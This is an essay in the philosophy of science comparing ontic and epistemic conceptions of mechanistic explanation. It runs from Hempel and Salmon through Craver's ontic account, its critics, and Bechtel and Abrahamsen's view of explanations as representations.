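# Ontic and Epistemic Readings of Mechanistic Explanation, and the Case for a Weaker Ontic Constraint on Models

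## Mechanisms, models and three questions about explanation

Scientists explain much of what they study by showing how it works. For instance, the Earth stays warm because sunlight passes through the atmosphere, the ground re-emits its energy as infrared radiation, and gases such as carbon dioxide absorb that radiation on its way out. Philosophers of science call this a mechanistic explanation. It describes the parts of a system, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the thing to be explained. Hochstein observes in *Mechanistic Mayhem* that this has become one of the dominant views of scientific explanation, especially in the philosophy of biology, neuroscience and cognitive science.

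Philosophers who share this view still disagree about what the explanation is in such a case. On the ontic reading (from the Greek for "being"), it is the mechanism itself, the gases and radiation in the atmosphere. On the epistemic reading (from the Greek for "knowledge"), it is a representation of the mechanism, such as a diagram, a text or a set of equations, from which somebody can come to understand the warming. On a weaker version of the ontic reading, explanations are representations, but they must correspond to the real mechanism in specified respects.

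### Phenomenon, mechanism, model

A phenomenon is a single event, a regularity, or a capacity that needs explaining. In a wind-up watch, for example, the phenomenon is that the hands go round at a steady rate after somebody winds it.

Phyllis Illari and Jon Williamson proposed in 2012 that a phenomenon's mechanism is made up of entities and activities whose organisation makes them "responsible for" it. Mechanists have since broadly adopted a "minimal" definition, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), and it differs from this one only in detail. In the watch, the entities are the spring, the gears and the hands. The activities are unwinding, pushing and turning, and the organisation is the way the teeth engage. Without that organisation, the same parts would not keep time. The phrase "responsible for" is usefully loose, because a mechanism may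 produce an outcome at the end of a chain of events, underlie a capacity of the whole system, or hold something steady.

The "New Mechanists", the philosophers who revived the topic in the 1990s and 2000s, do not require a mechanism to be a machine like the watch, with a designer, a purpose and neatly separate parts. A living cell has a mechanism for making proteins although nobody designed it. Mechanisms may involve chance, and their parts may be scattered through the system. They also have no ready-made boundaries in nature, because what belongs to a mechanism depends on its relevance to the phenomenon. The engraving on the watch case is not part of the timekeeping mechanism because it contributes nothing to timekeeping, but an explanation of why the lid glitters would have to include it.

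A model is any representation of a system, whether in equations, a diagram, a simulation or words. Scientists use models because, as the book *Scientific Representation* notes, they can study a model to discover features of reality. A watchmaker's drawing of the gears is a model, and so is an equation that gives the angle of the minute hand at each moment. The drawing can misrepresent the watch by putting a gear in the wrong place. The equation may be perfectly accurate about the minute hand even though it doesn't represent the gears.

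### Explanation as argument from laws

Mechanists developed their view against the covering-law account of explanation, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in 1948. Hempel was a leading logical empiricist, a member of the movement that tried to rebuild the philosophy of science on logic and observation. The central version of the account is the deductive-nomological model, where "nomological" means roughly "having to do with laws". In this model, an explanation consists of an explanandum, a sentence that describes the phenomenon, and an explanans, the sentences that account for it. Gim (2023), in *The ontic-epistemic debates of explanation revisited*, lists Hempel's four conditions: the explanandum must follow logically from the explanans, and the explanans must contain general laws, have empirical content and be true. The law must also be necessary to the argument.

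A warm balloon gives a simple case:

- Law: every gas expands when its temperature rises at constant pressure.
- Condition: the gas in this balloon grew warmer at constant pressure.
- Conclusion: the gas in this balloon expanded.

Not every true generalisation can serve as the law. Hempel gave the example "all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald". Even if this is true, it does not explain why any particular member is bald, because it holds only by accident. Hempel never found a satisfactory general test for telling laws from accidental generalisations.

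A good argument of this kind makes the outcome expectable. Someone who knew the law and the condition beforehand would have expected the balloon to swell, and for Hempel, understanding why it swelled means seeing that it was to be expected. Explanation and prediction therefore have the same form and differ only in whether the conclusion is already known. For statistical laws, he required only that the explanans make the outcome highly probable. If most people who take penicillin recover from a streptococcus infection, that fact and the fact that Jones took penicillin together explain Jones's recovery.

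Causes have no independent role in Hempel's account. He did not deny that many explanations cite them, but as an empiricist he distrusted the notion of cause until somebody had analysed it, and he took a causal claim to imply a regularity connecting cause and effect. Michael Scriven objected that everyday explanations don't need laws. Salmon's *The Second Decade (1958-67)* illustrates the dispute with a car radiator that bursts because the car stood outside overnight without antifreeze and the temperature fell to 10° F. Hempel answered that the explanation includes the law about freezing water, which goes unstated because everyone knows it. Scriven replied that the law may justify the explanation if someone challenges it, but that the explanation was already complete without it. Neither could easily get the other to give up his position. Arguments that meet all of Hempel's conditions but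 explain nothing did more damage to his account.

A flagpole 10 metres high casts a shadow when the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon. Because light travels in straight lines, *h* = *s* × tan θ, where *h* is the height of the pole, *s* is the length of its shadow and θ is the angle of the sun. We can derive from the height and the angle that the shadow is 10 metres long, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. We can also use the equation to derive the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, but nobody thinks that the shadow explains the height of the pole. Both derivations are sound and rest on the same laws, so explanation has a direction that logical consequence lacks.

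The other standard case concerns relevance. Every man who regularly takes birth-control pills fails to become pregnant; John Jones is a man who regularly takes them; therefore John Jones fails to become pregnant. The premises are true, the conclusion follows, and the argument depends on the generalisation, but the pills are not the reason Jones fails to become pregnant. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* points out that denying the generalisation the status of a law requires a principled reason, and Hempel's account did not supply one. Wesley Salmon, the American philosopher who devised the example, concluded from such cases that an irrelevant premise ruins an explanation even though it does no harm to an argument.

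### Salmon's turn to causes

Michael Friedman and Philip Kitcher tried to mend the account by adding the idea of unification, on which an explanation helps by showing that many facts follow from few assumptions or few patterns of argument. Salmon instead concluded that explanations should not be arguments at all.

Salmon first defined explanatory relevance statistically. A factor *C* is relevant to an outcome *B* within a population *A* if it changes the probability of the outcome, that is, if P(*B* | *A* and *C*) differs from P(*B* | *A*). This definition excludes birth control pills from the explanation of why a man does not become pregnant, because his probability of pregnancy is zero whether or not he takes them. Among women the pills change the probability, so they remain part of the explanation. The flagpole problem remains unsolved because statistical relevance runs both ways. If *C*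 raises the probability of *B*, then *B* raises the probability of *C*.

Probabilities also do not settle which causal story is true. A falling barometer and a coming storm occur together because falling air pressure causes both. Once we know the pressure, reading the barometer does not help us predict the storm. But we would see the same pattern of statistical dependence and independence if barometers lowered the air pressure and the lower pressure then caused the storm.

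By 1984 Salmon had given up the purely statistical approach and was describing causes directly. In his causal-mechanical model, a causal process is one that can carry a mark. A scuff made on a baseball in flight travels on with the ball, whereas a dent in a moving shadow lasts only as long as something keeps making it. A causal interaction is a meeting of two processes that changes both, as when two cars collide and dent each other. In this model, we explain an event by tracing the processes and interactions that led up to it, or the ones that make it up. Rising temperature explains the balloon's expansion in the first way, and faster molecules striking the skin with greater force explain it in the second, which Salmon called constitutive and left largely undeveloped. Whether a process *can* carry a mark depends on what would happen if someone marked it, which is awkward for an empiricist.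 Salmon regretted this and never found a fully satisfying way to avoid it.

The words "epistemic" and "ontic" entered the discussion through a technical issue about probability. Salmon, in *The Fourth Decade (1978-87)*, a chapter of his 1989 history, credits the contrast to a 1977 article by Alberto Coffa. In Hempel's statistical explanations, Coffa noticed, the probability measures how strongly the premises support the conclusion, so a higher probability makes a better explanation. In Salmon's, the probability describes the world and only has to be correct. The difference matters when the event is improbable. Only about a quarter of people with latent untreated syphilis develop paresis, a form of paralysis. When someone does, Hempel's requirement of high probability rules out syphilis as the explanation, though a physician would readily cite it. Coffa called Hempel's conception epistemic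 and Salmon's ontic.

Salmon then extended the contrast to explanation in general. On the epistemic conception, in its classic form, an explanation is an argument that shows that the event was to be expected. On the ontic conception, explaining an event means fitting it into patterns, usually causal ones, that exist in the world. (In a 1984 paper, *Scientific Explanation*, he added a "modal" conception, on which explaining an event means showing that it had to happen, but it plays little part in what followed.) He found both ideas in Hempel's main essay. Near the beginning, Hempel writes that an explanation shows that the phenomenon "was to be expected", and at the end that science shows how phenomena "fit into a nomic nexus", a network of laws. Salmon proposed replacing "nomic" with "causal".

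The term "ontic" already covered two different claims. Coffa held that the explanation of an event *is* whatever brought it about. On his view, the explanation exists whether or not anyone discovers it, and the sentences we call explanations only report it. Salmon also endorsed the ontic conception, yet he wrote that we explain "by providing information about these patterns", and people provide information with words and diagrams. One can accept everything Salmon showed about flagpoles and barometers without choosing between these claims.

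### The contrast changes hands

After 2000 the mechanists adopted Salmon's vocabulary and his interest in causes, and they developed the constitutive kind of explanation he had only sketched. Carl Craver, who had studied at Pittsburgh, where Salmon taught, defended an ontic view of mechanistic explanation. William Bechtel and Cory Wright, equally committed to mechanisms, called explanation an epistemic activity. Gim remarks that this was an odd dispute in Salmon's terms, because everyone in it had rejected the position that the word "epistemic" was coined to describe. Bechtel does not think that explanations are deductions from laws. On his view a labelled drawing of a cell can be an explanation, though it would have failed every formal test that Hempel set. The debate had moved from Salmon's contrast between arguments and causes to one between mechanisms and representations of them.

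It helps to separate three questions covered by the terms "ontic" and "epistemic". Gim distinguishes three dimensions of the debate in much the same way. Oleksowicz (2023), in *Ontic or epistemic conception of explanation*, adopts Alisa Bokulich's distinction between a "conception" of explanation, which concerns what explanations are, and an "account", which concerns how they work.

*What is an explanation?* It may be a thing in the world, such as a mechanism or an event, or a representation of such things.

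*How do explanations work?* They may explain by deriving the phenomenon from laws, by giving its causes, or by unifying it with other phenomena. Hempel and Salmon disagreed chiefly about this question, and the flagpole and pill examples bear on it.

*What makes an explanation good?* Candidates include accuracy and completeness about the mechanism on one side, and intelligibility, generality and systematicity on the other.

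An answer to one of these questions does not determine the answers to the others. The point matters most for causes, where it is easy to miss. Explanations can work by citing causes without being those causes. Hempel regarded some explanations as causal, namely those whose premises include causal laws, but he also held that an explanans consists of sentences. A watchmaker who says that the hands stopped because the spring broke has cited a cause by making a statement about a spring. Bokulich takes this position too. *Representing and Explaining* rejects the idea that explanations are "full-bodied things in the world" and treats them as products of an activity that uses representations, which can still be about causes. Coffa's view shows that the independence also holds in the other direction. He located explanations in the world, but he identified them with lawful dispositions and had no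 particular interest in mechanisms.

The flagpole example shows that an explanation of the pole's height must mention something other than the shadow. It leaves open whether the explanation is the thing mentioned or the description that mentions it, so it cannot settle the newer dispute. A philosopher who thinks of explanations as representations may also judge them by how the world is, as Hempel did when he required the premises to be true.

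Both camps also accept that mechanisms are real. Realism was more openly at issue in the older debate. One of Coffa's objections to Hempel, which Salmon shared, was that an instrumentalist, who regards talk of molecules as a device for predicting observations, could readily accept the covering-law account. Bas van Fraassen, whose theory of explanation Salmon classed as epistemic, is agnostic about whether unobservable things exist. Mechanists who call explanation epistemic, by contrast, accept that ion channels and ribosomes exist. They distinguish the mechanism in nature from scientists' representation of it, and they need the mechanism to say what the representation is about. Oleksowicz argues that every conception of explanation makes explanations depend on how the world is, so this dependence cannot distinguish the ontic conception.

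## The strong ontic view: mechanisms as explanations

On the strong ontic view, a mechanism is itself the explanation of what it produces, and a description only reports that explanation. If a water pipe bursts on a cold night, Coffa would say that the freezing of the water is the explanation, and that the plumber reports this explanation to the owner.

Salmon was less definite. In his 1989 history he let defenders of the ontic conception say either that explanations exist in the world or that an explanation consists of sentences or propositions reporting what exists there. Bokulich (2016), in *Fiction As a Vehicle for Truth*, quotes his verdict that "either way of putting the ontic conception is acceptable". The choice matters more than he suggests. The pipe froze before anyone described it, so the explanation existed earlier on the first option than on the second. A philosopher who thinks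 that all explanations are representations can also agree that they report what exists.

Later defenders mostly put explanations in the world. In a passage from *Explaining the Brain* (2007), quoted in Wright's *Mechanistic explanation without the ontic conception* (2012), Craver writes that the ice on the road, the whiskey, the argument, the tears and the severed brake cables explain a car accident. Such explanations, he says, "are facts, not representations". Michael Strevens, whose *Depth* (2008) presents another influential causal theory of explanation, observes that philosophers sometimes talk of an explanation as something in the world and sometimes as an act of communication. He gives precedence to the first sense and holds that a set of causal facts explains a phenomenon.

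The view has some odd consequences. Bokulich points out that every object in the universe becomes an explanation, since each is responsible for something, however trivial. Wright and Van Eck (2018), in *Ontic Explanation Is either Ontic or Explanatory, but Not Both*, collect several more from the literature, including that a good and a bad explanation can never compete to account for the same phenomenon, and that scientists can describe explanations but never give them. A defender can accept all of this, because causes are everywhere and scientists do not make them, but still needs a reason to call causes explanations.

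### Four uses of "explain"

Craver (2014) makes the fullest case for this view in *The Ontic Account of Scientific Explanation*. He argues against philosophers who study explanation through the form of representations, such as Hempel's arguments or the mental models of cognitive science. He thinks they cannot distinguish explanation from prediction or description, or good explanations from bad ones, without taking a position on which features of the world do the explaining. Causes are one candidate, but he also allows laws, symmetries and relations of statistical relevance.

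He begins with the word. Jon, a neuroscience professor, is teaching a class about the action potential, the brief electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. Craver distinguishes four things that people might say:

- Jon explains the action potential. This is the communicative use, in which a speaker conveys something to an audience.
- The flux of sodium and potassium ions across the cell's membrane explains the action potential. This is the ontic use.
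- The Hodgkin–Huxley model explains the action potential. This is the textual use. The model is a set of equations from 1952 that relate the voltage across the membrane to the flow of ions through it.
- Jon's mental representation of the mechanism explains the action potential. This is the cognitive use, and Craver admits that it sounds strained, since English speakers would normally talk about understanding here.

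To show that these senses differ, he combines their subjects in one sentence. "Jon and the ion flux explain the action potential" sounds odd because ions cannot convey information to an audience and Jon cannot produce the phenomenon, so neither sense of "explain" fits both. "The ion flux and the Hodgkin–Huxley model explain the action potential" has a similar problem, because equations do not produce pulses in nerve cells. But if Jon had invited Hodgkin and Huxley to his class, it would be normal to say that Jon, Hodgkin and Huxley explained the action potential to the class.

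Unlike lectures, texts and mental representations, the ion flux does not depend on anybody to make or use it. Craver offers sentences that seem to require explanations to be independent in this way, such as that some phenomena have explanations but are too complex for anybody ever to understand or model, and that science aims to discover explanations. Fensholt (2017), in *Against the Linguistic Strategy for the Ontic Conception of Scientific Explanation*, points out that the second sentence would be silly if explanations were literally texts, because it would mean that scientists search through boxes for lost diagrams.

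These sentences have other readings, however. "It has an explanation that nobody will ever know" may mean only that something produces the phenomenon and nobody will find out what. Fensholt leans this way, and suggests that Craver's "ontic sense" is really a causal sense of "explain" with a loaded label. Or the sentence may mean that there is a correct account that nobody will give, just as a chess position can contain a winning move that neither player will find. Neither reading requires an explanation to be a physical thing, so the fact that people talk easily about explanations nobody has given doesn't settle what they are talking about.

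Craver also argues that the ontic use is basic and that the others depend on it. Suppose Jon teaches that black holes in the endoplasmic reticulum, a network of membranes inside the cell, produce action potentials. His students may follow the lecture and repeat it in the exam, but they will have only the illusion of understanding action potentials. Jon's lecture, notes and mental picture all fail because they do not match what produces action potentials. Fensholt accepts that they fail for this reason but denies that this supports Craver's argument. The example shows that Jon's explanation depends on the facts about ions. We can conclude that it depends on an *ontic explanation* only if we already call the ions an explanation, which is the point in dispute.

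### The argument from language

Salmon had also begun from the ambiguity of the word, and Wright and Van Eck distil from his writings and Craver's what they call the master argument for the ontic conception. In slightly simplified wording, it runs:

1. Speakers equivocate over the term "explanation".
2. They can equivocate over it only if it is ambiguous.
3. So the term is ambiguous.
4. So it has several senses.
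5. One of these senses, and a philosophically legitimate one, is the ontic sense.
6. In all its other senses, the term means an explanatory text.
7. Explanatory texts are not actual explanations but representations of them.
8. So actual explanations are ontic.

Wright and Van Eck grant everything up to step 4, because none of it favours either side. A "long-winded explanation" is an activity that may take seven minutes, and a "complicated explanation" is the product of such an activity. Someone who thinks that all explanations are representations will agree that "explanation" has both senses.

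The argument fails at step 5. A word can have several senses without any of them being ontic, and even if one is, it doesn't follow that philosophers should build a theory on it. Step 5 therefore needs independent support, as do steps 6 and 7. Even if the ontic sense is legitimate, Jon's lecture and the Hodgkin–Huxley equations might also be explanations, in senses that are no less basic. The argument avoids this result by treating them as mere "texts" about explanations. Wright and Van Eck trace this move to a remark in Salmon's history, that what we call explanations in language are statements reporting the actual explanation. Someone who doubts the ontic view has no reason to accept that what these statements report is the "actual" explanation.

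In *Re-re-reconciling the epistemic and ontic views of explanation*, Sheredos (2019) questions whether anyone holds the last steps in this form. Craver (2014) recognises texts as explanations in a sense of their own, so he should reject step 7. This correction is fair, but the argument still fails because Craver wants the ontic sense to have priority over the others, and listing the senses does not establish that priority.

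### Figures of speech

Everyday sentences are supposed to provide the independent support for step 5. Salmon noted that people outside philosophy properly say that the moon's gravitational attraction explains the tides, or that a drop in temperature explains the bursting of the pipes. Gravitational attraction and a drop in temperature are neither sentences nor propositions, so if these everyday sentences are literally true, some explanations are not representations.

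Wright denies that they are literally true. He argues that an explainer, in the literal sense, is a person, and that sentences that put a mechanism in the person's place are elliptical. They leave out the representation of the mechanism and the person who uses it, because everyone can supply them. "The drop in temperature explains the burst" is short for "we can explain the burst by citing the drop in temperature". Wright compares it with "my car refuses to start". No one infers from this that cars have a will, or that "refuse" has a special mechanical sense.

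If he is right, Craver's test of joining subjects is unreliable. "My brother and my car refused to start" is just as peculiar as the sentence about Jon and the ions, and the reason is that one half of it is a figure of speech. Linguists have other tests for ambiguity, and Wright finds that "explain" fails them. An ambiguous word can usually produce a true sentence that looks like a contradiction. "That bank is not a bank" is true of a riverside, but "to explain is to not explain" has no true reading. (A defender of the ontic sense might try "the ion flux explains the action potential but has never explained it to anybody", which is at least intelligible.)

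Wright also argues that "explains" does not mean "causes". If repeated exposure to loud noise caused a musician's hearing loss, it did so in the past, but it explains the loss now and will go on doing so. Similarly, we can say that someone could have prevented the cause of a fall, but hardly that someone could have prevented its explanation. This is rather weak evidence, because words with nearly the same meaning often behave differently in a sentence. "She is likely to win" is good English and "she is probable to win" is not, yet nobody concludes that likelihood and probability are different kinds of thing. At most, the examples show that defenders of the ontic view cannot simply swap one word for the other.

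Arthur Collins made the point about ellipsis more simply in 1966, with a comparison that Wright and Van Eck revive. If someone can open a door with a certain key, we say that the key opens the door. But "the key does not open anything until someone uses it". In the same way, Collins thought, a cause does not explain anything until someone who knows about it invokes it, for other people or for herself. Wright and Van Eck add the case of a dog whose kidneys fail after it eats grapes. A vet may say that the grapes explain the kidney failure without supposing that the grapes themselves do any explaining.

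The comparison is a good one, but defenders of the ontic view can use it too. A key fits its lock whether or not anyone turns it, and people can open the door with it because it fits. Defenders can say that the grapes stand in a similar relation to the kidney failure before any vet arrives, and that this relation is what they have always meant by "explanation". Collins shows that we need not call the relation an explanation, but he does not show that it doesn't exist.

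David-Hillel Ruben's argument, from 1990, tries to show that the word does not name a relation between events at all. Wright and Van Eck set it out as an inference:

- The hurricane explains the loss of life.
- The hurricane is the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday.
- Therefore, the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the loss of life.

If "explains" named a relation between two events, it should not matter how we describe them. Causation seems to work this way. If the hurricane caused the deaths, then so did the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday, because they are the same event. But Ruben judges it literally false that the event reported in *The Times* on Tuesday explains the deaths, since nobody learns why people died by being told this. He concludes that "the hurricane explains the deaths", despite its grammar, does not report a relation between a storm and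 some deaths.

Sheredos sees no reason why a defender of the ontic view should find the conclusion false. To such a defender, it means that a certain event, which a newspaper happened to describe, was responsible for the loss of life, whether we call that event a hurricane, a tropical storm or the event in *The Times*. The conclusion looks false only to someone who already thinks that explaining depends partly on what a listener can understand. Ruben does think so, since he treats explanation as a relation that always includes a person. Sheredos therefore charges that the argument begs the question. The charge is fair for this example, because whether the conclusion seems false depends entirely on the reader's view of explanation.

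Wright and Van Eck have another argument that does not depend on such a verdict. People also say that a Kepler orbit "describes" the motion of a planet, and that a protein's primary structure "describes" the sequence of its amino acids. If everyday speech shows that there are explanations out in the world, it should also show that there are descriptions out there, which nobody believes. Defenders of the ontic view therefore need a reason beyond everyday speech to take talk of explaining literally but not talk of describing.

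Craver's appeal to everyday speech also depends on which language we consult. He concedes in a footnote that the German verb *erklären* is not ambiguous in the way he takes "explain" to be, because it contains the idea of making something clear. As Fensholt remarks, he gives no reason for preferring the English. Fensholt also notes that the *Oxford English Dictionary* first records "explain" in 1425, in the sense of making something plain, and has no example of the ontic use before 1786. This history counts against Craver's claim that the ontic sense is basic in the language, but we can learn little about explanation from it, just as we cannot learn whether atoms can be split from the fact that "atom" originally meant something indivisible.

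Phyllis Illari has replied to the linguistic critics that argument cannot talk anyone out of a usage, so Craver may call mechanisms explanations if he wants to. Wright and Van Eck think this amounts to the theory of language held by Humpty Dumpty in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who makes words mean whatever he chooses. Sheredos sides with Illari. He recommends what W. V. Quine called semantic ascent, in which disputants temporarily discuss the word instead of the thing to find out what each means by it. They can then judge a sense of "explanation" by how useful it is in analyzing scientific practice.

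This seems the right way to treat the word, but it changes what the strong ontic view can claim. Salmon and Craver appealed to existing usage to show something about explanations. If the view now rests on a decision to use "explanation" for mechanisms, "explanations are mechanisms" is true by definition and needs no argument. Wright anticipated this move and called it "theft over honest toil". He also doubted it would be useful, since we already have the words "mechanism" and "cause".

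### Particular causes and general explanations

Wright and Van Eck think that most important scientific explanations are of types of phenomena rather than particular instances. A cardiology textbook explains heart disease in general, not Smith's in particular, and may well have been published before Smith fell ill. A neuroscientist who studies one strain of laboratory rat leaves out much of what is in each animal's brain, then tries to extend the results to other strains, mice, leeches and humans. Physicists drew on a great many proton collisions when they announced the Higgs boson, and they explained a type of event rather than a single collision.

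The favourite examples of the ontic view, by contrast, are causes that belong to one occasion, such as the severed brake cables in Craver's accident. Salmon imagined a detector that registers 99 per cent of the photons that hit it and never clicks when there is no photon. When it clicks, he said, a photon caused the click and explains it. If explanations are what bring phenomena about, they have to be particular things like this photon, because only particular things act. As Wright and Van Eck put it, "The class of hammering-events pounds no nails." Similarly, one action potential can trigger the release of neurotransmitter from one cell, but the action potential in general, as a textbook draws it, cannot.

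The ontic view therefore faces a dilemma. Explanations can be either the particular things that cause phenomena or the general explanations that scientists mostly want, but not both. Salmon himself supplied half of this argument in 1975, when he wrote that other philosophers had persuaded him that explanations of particular events seldom have real scientific import, as opposed to practical value.

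A defender of the strong ontic view can appeal to general causation. Smoking causes emphysema, and this is a fact about smoking and emphysema, not just about one smoker. Wright and Van Eck answer, following the philosopher D. H. Mellor, that such a claim only generalises over particular cases in which a smoker's habit damaged that smoker's lungs. On this account the general claim is true, but there is no general cause in addition to the particular ones. A defender who rejects this account can keep general causation, but must give up most of the standard examples. The defender also can't use Salmon's theory of causal processes as the foundation, because it concerns particular objects such as a scuffed baseball.

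Another response is to say that facts are causes. Facts can be general. They can also be negative, which helps with the separate problem of explaining an event by something that did not happen. In April 2010 a blowout preventer, a device for sealing an oil well, failed to engage, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico. We naturally say that the failure explains the spill, but a failure to engage is not an object or a process. It is easier to treat the fact that the device did not engage as the cause. Strevens already speaks of causal facts. But many philosophers take a fact to be a true proposition, and on most accounts a proposition cannot cause an oil spill. Propositions are also close to the sort of thing that the ontic view set out to avoid. This response therefore requires an account of what facts are, including negative, disjunctive and conditional ones. Wright and Van Eck allow that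 such an account may be possible, but they know of no defender of the ontic view who has tried to give one.

A defender of the strong ontic view could say that the world itself contains general features, which many hearts or many neurons share. Wright and Van Eck quickly dismiss this idea, arguing that abstraction is something minds do, so its products are mental too. This does not follow, since coins that people sort by metal were copper or silver before anyone sorted them. The better objection is that a shared feature does not act. Salmon often said that explanations fit events into patterns in the world, and a pattern can certainly extend over many cases. But if the pattern is the explanation, then the explanation is no longer "whatever produced" the phenomenon, as it was for Coffa. Bokulich adds that this defense would take on the problem of universals, about whether anything real corresponds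 to a general term, merely to save a theory of explanation.

A less demanding view is that mechanisms are particular and that generality comes in when scientists describe them. Wright and Van Eck find this view in the recent work of Stuart Glennan, another leading mechanist, who writes that abstractions and idealisations help scientists find generality among particular, local mechanisms. On this account, each patient's heart disease has its own causes, and the textbook describes what they have in common. The account is sensible, but it makes the textbook's description the general explanation.

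Sheredos has long argued that the ontic view cannot handle general explanations, and Wright and Van Eck cite him as an ally. He nevertheless rejects their dilemma because, he says, it assumes that an explanation without generality is scientifically worthless, which a defender of the ontic view has no reason to concede. Scientists also ask how a particular neuron fired on a particular occasion, and geologists want to know what happened at the end of the Cretaceous as well as what asteroid impacts do in general. Requiring every explanation to be general means requiring it to succeed in the way representations do, which again begs the question.

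His objection counts against the title of Wright and Van Eck's paper, which says that no explanation can be both ontic and explanatory. But the difficulty remains for anyone who claims, as Craver did in 2007, that mechanisms explain phenomena such as neurotransmitter release, which occur countless times in countless animals. Sheredos proposes that the ontic view may help to analyse explanations of particular events, but that only an epistemic view suits general explanations. A defender of the strong ontic view who accepts this division can no longer claim to say what explanations are across science.

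### Good and bad explanations

The other main objection starts from Craver's own description of ontic explanations. He writes that they are not true or false, or more or less complete, and that there is no question of their being good or bad: "They just are." Yet he also says that a philosophical theory of explanation should distinguish explanation from other scientific achievements, such as prediction and measurement, and good explanations from bad ones.

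Bokulich argues that the statement of these goals is incoherent if we read "explanation" in the ontic sense throughout. A flux of sodium ions is not a scientific achievement on a par with measurement, because scientists don't produce it, and a theory cannot distinguish good fluxes from bad ones. In her view, the statement sounds reasonable only because both writer and reader slip back into thinking of explanations as things that scientists produce. Bokulich calls this habit "doublespeak" and believes it makes the ontic conception look more plausible than it is.

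Craver answers that the norms apply to texts, a term he uses broadly to cover models, diagrams and lectures. Doctors once thought that emotional stress caused gastric ulcers, but we now know that a bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, causes them. A text that attributes ulcers to the bacterium is better than one that attributes them to stress because of how ulcers actually arise. The bacterium itself is neither a good nor a bad explanation in the evaluative sense. On this view, the ontic explanation is the standard by which we judge texts. Craver also reserves the terms "idealised" and "abstract" for representations.

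This shows that the view is not contradictory. A landscape is neither an accurate nor an inaccurate map, yet we judge maps by it. Bokulich's substitution shows that Craver uses one word in two senses, sometimes on the same page, but a careful reader can tell which one he means each time. The comparison also reveals a problem with this answer, because no one says that the landscape is the *real* map and that the sheet of paper only reports it. If the things that scientists propose, compare and improve are texts, then a theory that distinguishes good explanations from bad ones is a theory of texts, and calling the bacterium "the explanation" adds nothing to it. Wright and Van Eck go further and argue that to talk of standards for texts is to concede the whole debate to the epistemic view.

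Strevens has more difficulty than Craver in saying that some explanations are better than others. Craver distinguishes four senses of "explanation" and can say that explanations in three of them are open to criticism. Strevens says he will use the word only in its worldly sense, so he has to apply judgments of better and worse to something other than explanations.

### Causes that nobody has described

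The arguments for the strong ontic view do not establish it. Everyday speech does not settle the question, and real mechanisms are not explanations merely because good descriptions depend on them. The arguments against the view are less decisive than Wright and Van Eck suppose, because several of them persuade only readers who already think explanations are representations. One can therefore still call mechanisms explanations, provided one specifies that sense of the word and does not expect it to cover general explanations without further metaphysics.

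Whatever the word "explanation" refers to, the facts about what produces a phenomenon do not depend on how anyone describes it. *Helicobacter pylori* was causing ulcers while doctors were still blaming stress. It would have continued to do so if nobody had ever found it, and no change in how doctors described ulcers could have made stress the cause in those patients. Craver's remark that some phenomena have explanations nobody will ever know is right about this, and Wright accepts the point too. He agrees that good causal explanations correctly describe the causal structure of the world, and denies only that the structure is itself the explanation.

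## The epistemic view: explanations as representations

On the epistemic view, an explanation is something people make out of words, diagrams, equations or thoughts. Suppose a loudspeaker starts to squeal during band practice. The microphone is picking up the speaker's sound and sending it back to the speaker, which plays it louder, and the loop repeats. Wright uses this example to distinguish the loop from the account of it, and counts only the account as an explanation. The account refers to things, may be approximately true, and may rest on good or bad evidence. None of this applies to the loop, which consists of vibrations in guitars, amplifiers and air.

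He starts from the verb "explain," which he takes to mean working with representations of something in order to understand how or why it happens. "An explanation" names what this work produces. Wright and Van Eck add that explanations are meant to provide knowledge of the world, so they are judged by the standards for knowledge. They call explanations "complexes," or structured assemblies, of representations, and they allow almost any kind of representation, from diagrams of causes to differential equations. Under this definition Hempel's arguments are explanations, and so are the mental models that some psychologists think people reason with. To learn how a representation explains something, we have to look at particular versions of the view.

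In *Explanation* (2005), Bechtel and Abrahamsen give the version of the epistemic view that mechanists know best. They credit Salmon with seeing why it matters that mechanisms are real, but they call explaining "essentially a cognitive activity" and say that scientists do it with models of the mechanism, which may be in their heads or on paper.

They offer two quick arguments. First, an incorrect explanation still appeals to a mechanism, but no such mechanism operates in nature, so the explanation cannot be a mechanism in nature. Second, many mechanisms operated long before scientists discovered them and used them in explanations. Neither argument would persuade Craver. He can say that an incorrect explanation is a text that matches no ontic explanation, and that ontic explanations, like mechanisms, existed before anyone discovered them. The stronger argument for the epistemic view is that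 it can describe so much of scientists' explanatory work.

### Diagrams, simulations and squid

Hempel thought of explanations as sentences joined by logic. Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that biologists often read a paper's abstract and then go straight to the figures. A diagram of the heart shows at a glance that the two upper chambers pump together and then the two lower chambers do the same, whereas a text has to mention the chambers one by one. Diagrams are even more useful for feedback. When a cell breaks down sugar, it makes pyruvate, which it converts into acetyl-CoA. If too much acetyl-CoA accumulates, it inhibits the enzyme that makes pyruvate. A dotted arrow running back up the page shows this immediately. Jill Larkin and Herbert Simon argued in 1987 that a diagram and a text can contain the same information but differ in how easily a reader can find it and draw conclusions from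 it.

A diagram does not move, however, so its readers must imagine the parts moving. To study how they do this, the psychologist Mary Hegarty recorded people's eye movements and reaction times while they solved problems about pulleys. Her subjects worked out the motion of one pulley at a time, although in a real system all the pulleys turn at once. They also found it much harder to reason backwards through the system than forwards. Bechtel and Abrahamsen conclude that people understand a mechanism by simulating it, and that this simulation takes the place of deduction in Hempel's account.

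People can do this only for fairly simple systems, because they lose track when many parts act on each other at once. Engineers therefore put scale models in wind tunnels, and scientists write equations or programs and use computers to calculate the interactions. On the epistemic view, these tools are part of explaining, just as the diagram is.

Craver thinks complex mechanisms count against the view. He argues that scientific explanation has no principled limit on its complexity but human minds do, so we should not model explanation on human minds. This is a good objection to anyone who puts explanations entirely inside individual heads. It has less force against Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who count equations and physical models as representations too. Craver suggests that Jon, his neuroscience professor, understands the action potential when he can say how it would differ if, for example,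 the ion concentrations or the shape of the cell were different. A biologist with a simulation of a thousand reactions can answer many such questions by changing a value and running the program again. It is harder to say whether this means she understands the mechanism or only has a reliable way to find out what it will do. That probably depends on whether she can also tell which reactions were responsible for the result.

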